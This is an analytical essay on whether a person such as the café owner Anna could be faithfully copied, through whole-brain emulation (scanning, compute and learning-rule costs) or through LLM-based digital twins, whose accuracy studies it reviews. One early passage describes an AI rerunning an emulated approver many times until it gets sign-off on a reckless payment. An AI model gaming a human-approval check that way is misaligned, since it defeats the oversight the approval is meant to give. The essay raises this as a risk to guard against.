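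The comparison allows only for errors that act like noise, so a copy with a consistent bias would still be a bad copy. In a reply to Yudkowsky's account of faithful simulation, Christiano suggests asking how hard it is to tell the model from the original by their inputs and outputs. That standard already avoids the worry about chaos. But nobody can restart Anna and rerun the same Tuesday, so anyone estimating her probabilities has to use other days and hope they are similar enough.

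### When another possible Anna is not enough

Suppose a chain offers to buy the café, and Anna would accept in 60% of restarts. She will decide only once, and a single run of a perfect copy would disagree with her 48% of the time. If she would accept in 98% of restarts, they would disagree only about 4% of the time. So chaos matters mainly for close decisions. In the 60% case, running the copy a thousand times would be more useful than running it once, because about 600 acceptances would show that the decision was close and that someone should ask Anna.

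An AI could also cheat by running the copy many times. Suppose Anna and her copy would each approve a certain reckless payment in 1% of restarts. An AI that runs the copy 100 times, with fresh noise each time, has a 63% chance of at least one approval. The real Anna would become suspicious of the repeated requests, but a copy restarted from the same state wouldn't remember them. Whoever relies on the copy would have to set in advance how many times to run it and how many approvals are enough.

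Long deliberation is a harder case, because early accidents can have permanent effects. In a simple model, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, and the first few draws strongly influence where. A perfect copy of the urn would follow the same rules but could easily end up mostly blue when the original was mostly red.

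If moral reflection is like this, an Anna who happens to think of one argument in her first week might end up, thirty years later, with values that another restart of her would reject. A faithful copy would reproduce the whole range of conclusions, but no single one would be what "Anna would conclude". Better emulation could not solve this problem for indirect normativity. A definition could fix the random numbers to get a unique answer, but different random numbers would have given another. Averaging the conclusions might produce a compromise that no version of Anna would accept.

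Unlike the urn, reflection might eventually lead Anna to accept the good arguments whatever order she meets them in, and then early accidents wouldn't affect where she ends up. Nobody knows whether reflection works this way or more like the urn. A real person can deliberate for thirty years only once, so the best way to find out might be to run a faithful copy many times and see whether it keeps reaching the same conclusions.

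Some jobs need Anna's actual answer because other people have to coordinate with her. Suppose she is abroad, about to sign a lease on a room for either 40 or 60 customers, and her business partner has to order the chairs today. If the copy says 60 and Anna signs for 40, her partner will have ordered too many chairs, even though both choices were typical of her. A copy could still help with questions she would answer the same way in nearly every restart, such as which supplier she refuses to use. But if she is undecided about the room, her partner will have to call her before ordering the chairs.

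## What copying and running a brain would take

Chaos and quantum noise would stop a copy of Anna from repeating her exact words for long, but they probably wouldn't stop it from having her habits. To make the copy, somebody would have to preserve her brain, slice or expand it, image it, trace the neurons in the images, work out what each neuron does, run the resulting model on a computer, and give the model some kind of body.

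Many of the cost estimates for this work come from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the sceptical 2026 memo posted on the forum LessWrong. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* credits it to a user called djbinder. This is almost certainly Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, because djbinder's profile on another forum lists the same employers and physics doctorate as AI Frontiers' biography *Damon Binder*. He used the language model Claude extensively for the estimates and the writing, and a few of the details are wrong.

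### From a brain to a wiring diagram

No known method can image every synapse in a living brain, so the scan would kill Anna unless she was already dead. Technicians first fix the tissue with chemicals so its structure stops changing. They then need images that show details about 15 nanometres across, fine enough to tell one synapse from the next. The chemical steps alone take several weeks, and spending more money would not shorten them.

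An electron microscope can easily resolve synapses, but only in very thin sections, and Binder estimates that a human brain would yield 30 to 40 million sections. Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain this way, and Binder's statement that 20 microscopes did it in about four years is really a calculation from the microscopes' speed. A mouse brain contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ cubes 10 nanometres wide, so one microscope imaging 200 million cubes a second would need about 80 years, or 20 microscopes four years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so scanning it would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost something like $100 billion at current prices.

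The alternative is to soak the tissue in a gel that swells until an ordinary light microscope can see the synapses. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), compares the gel to the absorbent material in nappies. Expanding Anna's brain 16-fold in every direction would give it a volume of about five cubic metres, so technicians would first cut it into about 1.2 million cubes, each a millimetre wide. (Binder's appendix has each cube swelling to 16 centimetres across. It should be 16 millimetres, so the laboratory could be much smaller than he suggests.)

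The best current version of this method would need about 900,000 microscope-years to image a human brain. Another kind of light microscope works 56 times faster, but its images are too blurry to trace neurons. With a microscope that combined this speed with the current method's sharpness, a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years and cost perhaps $4 billion. Extrapolating from mice instead, Schons estimates about $100 billion for the first human wiring diagram and tens of billions for each later one.

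The pictures would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage in the whole world in 2025. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce them to about 19 exabytes. Most of this data is useful only until the tracing is finished. The wiring diagram would take about two petabytes, which is close to Sandberg's estimate.

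Software then follows each neuron from picture to picture, and people correct it where it has broken one neuron into pieces or joined two together. Correcting a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Proofreaders of a sample of human cortex spent about three and a half hours on each neuron. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take 150 million people a year. But AI seems more likely to take over this step than any other. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a Google system, PATHFINDER, that reportedly lets proofreaders get through 84 times as much good-quality image data.

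### Worms, flies, fish, mice and people

Both Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons survey what researchers have managed so far:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for about ten individuals | About half |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Tens of thousands |
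| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | Tiny samples, in patients |

Nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at the same time, even in the worm.

Sceptics often cite the worm C. elegans, which still has no faithful emulation even though its wiring diagram was published in 1986. Schons attributes this to a lack of recordings of its neural activity. Recording is difficult because a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, crawls in a realistic zigzag but can't learn, and it doesn't represent any particular worm.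 Even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses, so a model of a typical worm wouldn't be a copy of any one of them.

Attempts to model fly brains have gone better. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the complete wiring diagram of a female fly's brain into a working model. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. Shiu's team adjusted only one number, the strength assigned to every synapse. They set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

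They then compared the model's predictions about feeding and grooming with experiments on real flies, and 91% of the 164 predictions were correct, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu. That's impressive for a model with one adjustable number. But its neurons are silent until stimulated, and it doesn't reproduce flight, courtship or learning.

In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a simulated body. The fly moves, but it doesn't learn either. The 91% is a score for Shiu's model without a body, so it doesn't measure how closely Eon's fly matches a real fly's behaviour. A video of a simulated fly walking is weak evidence about its brain. In 2025 another team trained an ordinary artificial neural network to imitate the movements of real flies, and their simulated fly walks and flies convincingly without any model of a fly's neurons. To judge Eon's fly,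 one would need to know how much of the walking comes from the brain model rather than from the software that moves the legs.

The newer male map should help with this because it covers both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to our spinal cord. A model built from it could therefore include the neurons that drive the legs.

The zebrafish work is closest to what copying Anna would require, because it combines wiring and activity from the same individual. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva while it responded to what it saw, and then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has reconstructed at this resolution is slightly less than a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and proofreaders have fully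 corrected 104 of them.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a simulation of 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. It covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120th of real speed. They estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, but MRI can't show individual neurons or synapses, so nearly all of the wiring was guesswork. The model also had only about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as a human brain has. The simulation shows that a computer can handle a network of that size, but it provides almost no evidence that the model behaves like the scanned researcher's brain.

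### What the wiring leaves out

The strength and effect of a connection depend partly on molecules that an electron microscope can't distinguish. Expanded tissue shows more of them, because technicians can stain it for four to six proteins at a time and for up to about 20 in repeated rounds. Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of such labels.

In an experiment on worms, researchers activated neurons in the head one at a time and measured 23,433 pairs of neurons to see how the signals spread. The signals' routes often differed from those expected from the wiring diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that reach other neurons without passing through a synapse.

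The direct solution would be to record what every neuron does while Anna is alive. That would take about 17 trillion measurements a second, and the best current methods make about 20 million a second in a mouse. So researchers hope to learn how brain structure determines activity in small animals, where they can measure both, and then work out the activity of larger brains from their structure. Nobody knows yet whether that will work for people.

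In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Mandelbaum argues that these gaps undermine the whole idea of whole-brain emulation. Emulation appeals to people because it seems to let them copy a mind without understanding it, just by copying the parts and the connections. But serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals change how neurons respond, and can switch entire circuits on or off. A drug can make Anna calm, sleepy or excited without changing her wiring diagram. If the copy has to include these chemicals and their effects, its makers need to know and record much more than they had hoped. If it has to include every molecule, the project is hopeless for the foreseeable future.

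Mandelbaum's argument is a good one against copying a brain from its wiring alone, but few of the people who want to build a copy propose to do that. Schons, for example, thinks any serious emulation must include hormones, some cells that aren't neurons, and changes in the wiring. A model could also have any of many levels of detail between a wiring diagram and a list of every molecule. It could, for instance, use one number for the amount of serotonin in each small region of the brain and record which receptors each synapse has. Nobody has shown that this would be enough to emulate a person, but Mandelbaum's argument doesn't rule it out.

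Mandelbaum also argues that a computer copy of a brain might not be conscious. On some theories, a state is conscious because of what it does, such as being available for speech and reasoning, and a computer could reproduce that. On the biological theory, consciousness requires the particular machinery of brains. The philosopher Ned Block defends this view partly with an experiment in which people who briefly see twelve letters seem to see them all but can report only three or four. This suggests to Block that being conscious of something isn't the same as being able to use it. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a serious possibility. If it is true, a copy of Anna on ordinary chips would feel nothing. And if wanting something requires feeling something, the copy might have no desires and so never do anything.

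The last step is doubtful. An emulation that reproduces the signals that move Anna's fingers will type her reply, whether or not it feels anything and whether or not we call the cause a desire. If the copy does nothing, its makers must have got some of the signals wrong, and the question is again how much detail they need to copy.

(Giving the copy a body is a smaller problem. Mandelbaum accepts that anyone who could reproduce a whole human brain could probably also supply it with senses, movement and a few objects to interact with. For a stand-in that only answers emails, a keyboard and a screen might do, although an Anna who never gets hungry or tired may not stay Anna for long.)

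### Getting the learning right

A brain changes as it runs. Its synapses adjust within seconds, store memories over minutes and hours, and appear and disappear over days and weeks. Binder points out that most estimates for brain emulation leave out these slower changes. He thinks a copy without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but no longer.

A copy with slightly wrong learning rules has a different problem, because each day's errors become part of the brain that learns the next day. Suppose each day's complaints add one unit to Anna's wariness of customers, and she keeps a fraction r of her total overnight. Then her wariness w changes as

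w(tomorrow) = r × w(today) + 1.

If r is 0.9, her wariness settles at 10 units. Now suppose the copy starts with the same 10 units but keeps 95% overnight instead of 90%. The next day it's only 5% warier than Anna, which nobody would notice, so a test on the first morning would find nothing wrong. After a week it's 30% warier, and after a month nearly 80%.

These numbers are invented, and real brains have mechanisms that push overactive synapses back towards normal, so a copy that included them might drift less. But there is some evidence that learning is sensitive to small chemical changes. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, benzodiazepines make it harder to form memories, and a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think. Binder concludes that a copy with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original after long-term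 use of a drug, coherent and recognisable but with a somewhat different personality. That's an inference, since these drugs also affect the brain's immediate signals and nobody has a human emulation to test.

The brain's moment-to-moment processing seems more robust, because people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak. But such injuries can also change someone's personality.

The right rules are hard to find because the only methods that show a synapse in detail destroy it, so nobody can measure the same synapse twice. Researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, and examine each one once. Binder puts the cost at about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million, but he doesn't know how many it would take. Researchers could also simulate the molecules inside a synapse, but simulating ten seconds of activity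 in one tiny part of a neuron has taken about 2,400 processor-hours.

Researchers may not need to repeat this work for every person. People probably differ much more in their wiring than in their learning rules, so most of what researchers learned by copying Anna would also apply to copying her business partner.

### The computing bill

Zanichelli and colleagues provide estimates for a fairly detailed human model, which Binder uses as his starting point. It divides each neuron into five compartments and updates everything 10,000 times per second of brain time. Each neuron then needs about 3.45 million arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), and each synapse about 80,000:

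86 billion neurons × 3.45 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
170 trillion synapses × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The synapses account for 98% of the computation. Storing them at 16 bytes each would take about 2.7 petabytes of memory. These estimates of computation and memory exclude long-term learning, which Binder thinks would roughly double both.

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about 67 trillion operations a second on this kind of problem, so the arithmetic alone would require about 209,000 of them. Binder reduces this to between 10,000 and 40,000. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so nearly all of those 10,000 updates change nothing, and a program can save a lot of work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips have to store every synapse, even idle ones.

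The upper end of the range, 40,000 chips, is for a model that keeps all the synapses. Getting down to 20,000, Binder's central estimate, or to 10,000 would mean deleting many of the weakest ones. Nobody has tested whether a brain model still works properly after that, let alone whether it still behaves like the same person, so 40,000 is the safer figure for a stand-in.

For twelve people, the size of a company board or a jury, the totals are:

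| | One person | Twelve people |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, without Binder's savings | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Memory, without long-term learning | 2.7 petabytes | 32 petabytes |
| H100-class chips, with the savings | 10,000–40,000 | 120,000–480,000 |
| Rent at $2 per chip-hour | $20,000–80,000 an hour | $240,000–960,000 an hour |

Binder uses a forecast that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Running emulations of twelve people would take between 0.3% and 1.2% of that capacity, which is a lot of computing power for a meeting but within reach.

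Speed is more of a problem. All the chips have to finish one update and exchange signals before any of them can start the next, and Binder calculates that this limits a copy to about five times human speed. A hundred years of deliberation would then take 20 years and, at $40,000 an hour, cost about $7 billion per person. A superintelligence would presumably design more suitable chips, so this limit applies to current hardware rather than to emulation in general.

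Some estimates are much lower. Joe Carlsmith's widely cited 2020 estimate is that about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough to match what a human brain can do. Fifteen H100s can manage that, and 180 could do it for twelve people. But Carlsmith was estimating the computing needed to perform tasks as well as a brain, not to copy how a particular brain performs them. One way to copy Anna with less computing would be to train a smaller neural network to imitate her emulation. Binder thinks this might work for the next few seconds of her behaviour, but he's much less confident that it would capture how her beliefs change over years. It would also require building and running the expensive emulation first.

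Physics allows far better computers than today's. The physicist Rolf Landauer (not the psychologist who estimated the size of human memory) showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If every operation in the detailed model erased 1,000 bits, running Anna would take at least 40 watts, about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb. The 209,000 H100s would draw nearly 150 megawatts. Another physicist, Seth Lloyd, calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations a second. Even at 1,000 elementary operations for each arithmetic one, twelve people would use less than a billion-billion-billionth of that. These limits don't tell anyone how to build such machines, but they make it hard to argue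 that a superintelligence would be permanently short of computing power for a small group.

### Would a superintelligence need a year?

Schons guesses that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but thinks it could easily cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years. This first emulation would combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't be a copy of any particular person.

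A superintelligence could speed up a lot of this. It could trace neurons automatically, choose better experiments and write better software. Binder argues that it would still need about a year to copy a specific person, because living cells and chemical reactions take their time. He divides the work into three stages:

- **Learning rules, 3–12 months.** Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, and researchers would need at least one batch to find the rules and another to check them.
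- **Tests on mice, 2–4 months.** Somebody has to scan a mouse, run the copy and compare its behaviour with the original's. Each mistake costs weeks or months.
- **The human scan, 2–4 months.** This includes preparing the tissue, taking the pictures and tracing the neurons.

The stages mostly have to be done in sequence. Binder thinks they might take about six months with $10 billion of equipment and a lot of luck, but that more than a year is more realistic.

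The scanning time is the easiest to defend, but only if there are enough microscopes. If one brain takes 16,000 microscope-years, scanning it in three months requires 64,000 microscopes, and scanning twelve people at once requires 768,000. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. With fewer microscopes, the last member would wait years for a scan, and the copies would come from different times in the group's history.

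The estimate for the learning rules is much less certain, because it depends on how many experiments are needed. A superintelligence might replace most of them with good simulations. But a rule can look right for a month and go wrong after a year, as Anna's wariness might, so careful testing could take longer than Binder allows. Tests on mice can't help much, because even if a copied mouse found its way through a maze perfectly, that wouldn't show whether a copied person still gave the same advice.

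A superintelligence might still find a way to scan brains that nobody has thought of. Binder admits that he hasn't tried very hard to think of one, and he mentions "nanobots" only in passing. He rejects X-ray imaging because it would take millions of years to scan a human brain at its current speed. Another proposal uses viruses to give every neuron a genetic barcode, but the viruses would have to infect all 86 billion neurons while Anna was alive, and she would have to die before anyone could read the barcodes.

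A fast home internet connection could carry two petabytes in a year, at about 540 megabits a second. This weakens his more general argument that getting petabytes of data out of a living brain would require an extraordinary data rate. The difficulty is reaching 170 trillion synapses without damaging them. Machines small enough to travel through the capillaries would pass within a few hundredths of a millimetre of nearly every neuron, and they could measure synapses and send out only the results. Nobody knows how to build such machines, or how they would measure a synapse from that distance. Since wiring changes over days and weeks, a year-long scan would also combine parts of Anna's brain from January with parts from December. The scan would have to be much faster, or go back and correct the parts that had changed.

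Binder's year is a reasonable estimate for methods that people already understand, but a superintelligence might need less time. A year's delay would prevent anyone from using copied advisers in the first months after a superintelligence appeared, which was Binder's main question, but it would hardly matter if an AI were working out what people would value after a century of thought.

The destruction of the brain is a longer-lasting problem. If the technicians later find that they should have stained for one more protein, they can't scan Anna again, and they can't ask her whether the copy's answers are right. An AI that needed stand-ins for seven living philosophers would have to find seven who were willing to die, even though it could ask them for their views directly.

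## How well can particular people be predicted from records?

Researchers can already build a digital twin of Anna from her words alone, and they can check it against her own answers while she is alive. They have done this with several thousand people since 2024. The reported scores are often above 85% of the rate at which people give the same answers when asked again, but a model given no information about the person would also have achieved most of each score.

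### Building a twin and marking its answers

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built their twins like this:

1. They paid 2,058 Americans to answer 500 questions over three sessions. The questions covered background, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. Some were classic experiments on errors of judgement, and 40 asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price.
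2. They set aside each person's answers to 88 questions, which were the experiments and the products.
3. They turned the remaining answers into text, gave the text to a language model, and asked it to answer the 88 questions as that person would.
4. They compared the model's answers with the person's.
5. In a fourth session, about two weeks after the third, they asked the person the same 88 questions again.

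This method puts the whole record into the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Researchers can instead fine-tune the model, adjusting its parameters using many people's records and answers. A fine-tuned model can still have Anna's record in its prompt, but it has also learned from other people's data how records like hers relate to answers to the question. Toubia and colleagues tried about a dozen versions, in which they changed the model, summarized the record, told the model to reason first, or did some preliminary fine-tuning. All scored between 68% and 72%.

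Those percentages give credit for near misses. On each question,

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale.

If Anna answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her digital twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is 83%, because it missed by one-sixth of the scale's range. The main version of the twins averaged 71.7%. When people answered the same questions again, their second answers matched their first with 81.7% accuracy, so the twins were about 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers.

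### What a high score is worth

Even uninformed guesses score fairly high on this measure. A program that always answers 4 on a seven-point scale is never wrong by more than three points, so it would score 71% even if people's answers were spread evenly from 1 to 7. Answering at random would score 62%. In Toubia and colleagues' test, random answers scored 59.2%, which is 72% of the retest score. They didn't report the score for giving everyone the typical answer.

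*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides that comparison. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life stories, work, families and politics. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and took it again two weeks later. The researchers removed 27 questions that were too similar to the interview questions and scored the twins on the other 150, giving credit only for answers that exactly matched the person's.

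The most accurate of the first twins ran on GPT-4o and used both the person's interview and their other survey answers. They gave the person's answer 68.3% of the time. When retested, people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the twins reached 86% of the retest rate. But a program that gave the most common answer to each question for all 1,052 people would have been right 59.3% of the time, or 75% of the retest rate.

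A better measure is how far a twin gets from the typical answer towards the person's own consistency:

share of the gap = (accuracy − typical answer) / (retest − typical answer).

In late 2026, Park and colleagues revised the paper and rebuilt the twins with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Their results on this measure are:

| Method | Same answer as the person | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
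| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics only | 60.4% | 5% |
| GPT-4o with interview and survey | 68.3% | 45% |
| Decision trees with demographics and survey | 72.6% | 66% |
| Opus 5.5 with interview and survey | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B with interview and survey | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The newer twins are 92% as accurate as people repeating their own answers on a retest, but they achieve two-thirds of the improvement that depends on knowing the person. (Several of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.) The decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, did almost exactly as well, but they had to learn from other participants' answers to the same questions, which the prompted twins never saw.

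Retest is a useful yardstick but not an upper limit. Always predicting a refund matches Anna's decisions more often than a second, independent decision of hers would (70% against 58%). More generally, suppose a person gives the possible answers to a question with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and let m be the largest of them. Two independent answers agree with probability

r = p₁² + p₂² + …

Somebody who knows the person's habits perfectly, but not their mood that day, does best by always predicting the most likely answer, and is right with probability m. Since m² is one of the terms in the sum, r is at least m². Since no p is larger than m and they all add up to 1, r is at most m. So

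r ≤ m ≤ √r.

The same limits hold for averages over many questions. With r at 79.5%, a perfect predictor of habits would match between 79.5% and 89% of answers. Twins sometimes beat retest on individual questions. For example, GPT-4o twins given only the interview predicted whether people had a supervisor at work about 5% better than their own second answers did.

(The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent. Some participants probably remembered what they had said two weeks earlier, which would make them look more consistent than they are and put the true limit lower.)

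### New questions for the same people

The survey questions and experiments in these tests are well known, so their results may have been in a model's training data. To avoid this, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave 19 new studies to people who had taken the earlier 500-question survey. The studies covered topics such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods, and measured 164 outcomes. The researchers registered the outcomes and the main measures of performance in advance. Each twin ran on GPT-4.1 with all of the person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters.

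| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here again includes partial credit for near misses. The difference between the top two rows is small enough to be due to chance, so giving the model hundreds of a person's answers about their personality, reasoning and spending did not detectably improve on its predictions from facts such as age, income and party.

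The correlation column, which measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers, is slightly more encouraging. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose Anna rates her lack of control over her life at 2 out of 7 and her business partner rates his at 4. A model with only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A model with their full records might predict 3 for Anna and 5 for her partner. Both models are off by one point for each person, so they are equally accurate, but only the second correctly predicts that her partner feels less in control.

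For a stand-in, capturing the differences between people matters more than the accuracy score suggests. If every twin's answer is one point too high, somebody can ask a few real people, notice the error and subtract a point. No such correction works if the model gives Anna and her partner the same answer when they would answer differently. But an average correlation of about 0.2 is weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence.

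The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the answer of a twin with a full record was closer to the model's answer with no record than to that of the person it was meant to copy. Park and colleagues later ran a similar check with Opus 5.5 on 200 of their participants and got the opposite result. Twins with interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time.

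The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two tests involve different kinds of prediction. In the General Social Survey, the twin has Anna's views on most political subjects and predicts a missing one. In the new studies, it has her personality scores and predicts what she thinks of an algorithm that reads job applications, but knowing that she is conscientious isn't enough to determine that opinion.

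Some errors come from the model's own knowledge rather than from missing information about the person. Toubia and colleagues asked people to estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and 98.8% of their twins gave the correct answer, 54. Another question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5% of the people who take it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did.

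Peng and colleagues again found in their new studies that the twins showed more knowledge and good sense than the people they modeled, with one exception. The twins showed a strong human tendency to stick with the default option in a famous experiment, but not in a new one designed to test the same thing. They had probably learned how people behave in the famous experiment and didn't apply it to a situation that looked different. So a good score on famous experiments is weak evidence that a twin will make Anna's mistakes when her café faces something new.

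### Records that contain the right things

In June 2026, *Synthetic Personalities* reported much larger gains from personal data than the new American studies. It tested three fairly small open models on 500 people from a long-running German household survey, using 183 held-out questions. In the clearest comparison, one model scored 65–66% with no personal information, 70.6% with basic demographics and 76.2% with the full record. The full record therefore added about 11 points, compared with 1.4 points in the American studies. The highest score by any version of any model was 78.8%, and the highest correlation was 0.59.

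The full record was most useful for people and questions where the obvious guess was wrong. Going from demographics to the full record added 8.6 points on questions that the model answered badly without personal information, and 2.2 points on the easy questions.

But fewer than 4% of the held-out questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Most were about migration, housing, work, income and similar topics, where one fact often implies another. If Anna's record shows that she rents her flat, a model can answer several questions about mortgages. This mix of questions may explain much of the difference from the American results. The baseline was also a model's guess at the typical answer, and the panel's actual most common answers might have been harder to beat. Nobody asked the participants the same questions twice, so we can't tell how close 78.8% is to the limit set by how consistently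 people answer.

The November 2026 questionnaire study, by Di Cursi and colleagues, had much less text to work from. Its 125 people had written an average of 867 words each on Facebook, compared with about 6,500 words in each of the interviews. Even its successes are doubtful. Using the posts, GPT-4 predicted people's openness to experience with an average error of 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the general population's scores. But the error was about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of people and about 0.2 for the most open quarter, because the model had mostly guessed that people were open, and most of them were. Two other models did slightly better than GPT-4 without seeing any posts.

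A short record can work well if it covers the subject being predicted. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from an earlier survey, in which 301 young smokers had each rated ten messages about quitting. Given a person's background and seven of these ratings, the best models predicted each of the other three exactly 45–49% of the time, depending on what the person was rating. Without the earlier ratings, no model got above 39%.

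Seven ratings are far fewer than 500 survey answers, but they answer the same kind of question as the one being predicted. Part of the gain may come from learning who rates generously. Han and colleagues could have tested this by comparing their predictions with a rule that repeats each person's most frequent past rating, but they didn't include one. Even so, a few dozen of Anna's old replies to complaints would probably be more useful for her stand-in than a personality test.

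### When people have to act

The results above are about what people say, apart from a few hypothetical choices. Park and colleagues also had their participants play five games for real money. In one, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the twins' errors were between 0.27 and 0.29, whatever record they had. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21.

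People were more consistent than the twins were accurate, so random behaviour can't explain the whole failure. The interviews may not have revealed how people behave when real money is at stake, or the models may have missed it. The twins' choices were too close to the ones that earn the most money. Fine-tuning cut the error to 0.24, but only by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone. Someone who wants a stand-in to approve Anna's payments should worry more about the results of these games than about the survey results.

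A more direct approach is to train a model on what people do. *Synthetic Personalities* describes Centaur, a 2025 model based on a version of Meta's Llama. It was fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on and also worked on new tasks.

That is mainly evidence about how people in general behave in experiments. It doesn't show that Centaur can emulate Anna from a file about her. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the basis for their twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that the older Llama model underneath it, or their unfamiliar format, might be to blame, so this isn't a decisive test. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, a 2026 follow-up by Centaur's lead developer and others found that the extra training that turns a raw language model into a helpful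 assistant makes its behaviour less like people's, and that telling such an assistant to play a particular person did not improve its predictions of individuals.

### Predicting what happens to people

The Fragile Families Challenge was the competition in which the best entry for predicting children's school grades scored 0.19. Matthew Salganik and colleagues published its results in 2020. The 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including whether a family would be evicted and whether a parent would lose a job. No team predicted any of them well. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four predictors chosen by researchers who knew the subject.

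Some of the contrast with digital twins comes from the scoring. The competition's score was

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors from guessing the average),

so guessing the average earned nothing. On the accuracy scale used for many twins, it would have earned a respectable mark. To compare the two, suppose someone rescales the twins' answers in the best possible way. A correlation of r then gives an R² of r². The average correlation of 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found is worth about 0.04, and the best result in *Synthetic Personalities* is worth about 0.35. By this standard, a famous failure to predict children's grades six years ahead did better than the average twin did at predicting answers to new questions. The comparison is rough, because the competitors could train on other families' outcomes and most of the twins had no training of that kind.

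The teams in the competition used very different methods but tended to be wrong about the same families. If weak methods were the main problem, we would expect a better method to predict at least some of those families correctly. The shared errors suggest that the data lacked whatever made these families unusual, although the methods could all have missed the same patterns in the data.

The later interviews with 40 families supported this by revealing causes the survey had missed, such as the boy's schooling in the basement. Somebody could tell a stand-in about such events, but the problem would return for proposals that need Anna's conclusions after thirty years of reflection. Her conclusions may depend on whom she meets and what she reads in those years, which her records don't yet include.

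### Weak models, thin records or inconsistent people?

A superintelligence could improve on these results only to the extent that the errors come from weak models, because more intelligence can't supply missing facts or make Anna consistent. Most of the studies vary only one or two of these sources of error and don't separate the effects of the others.

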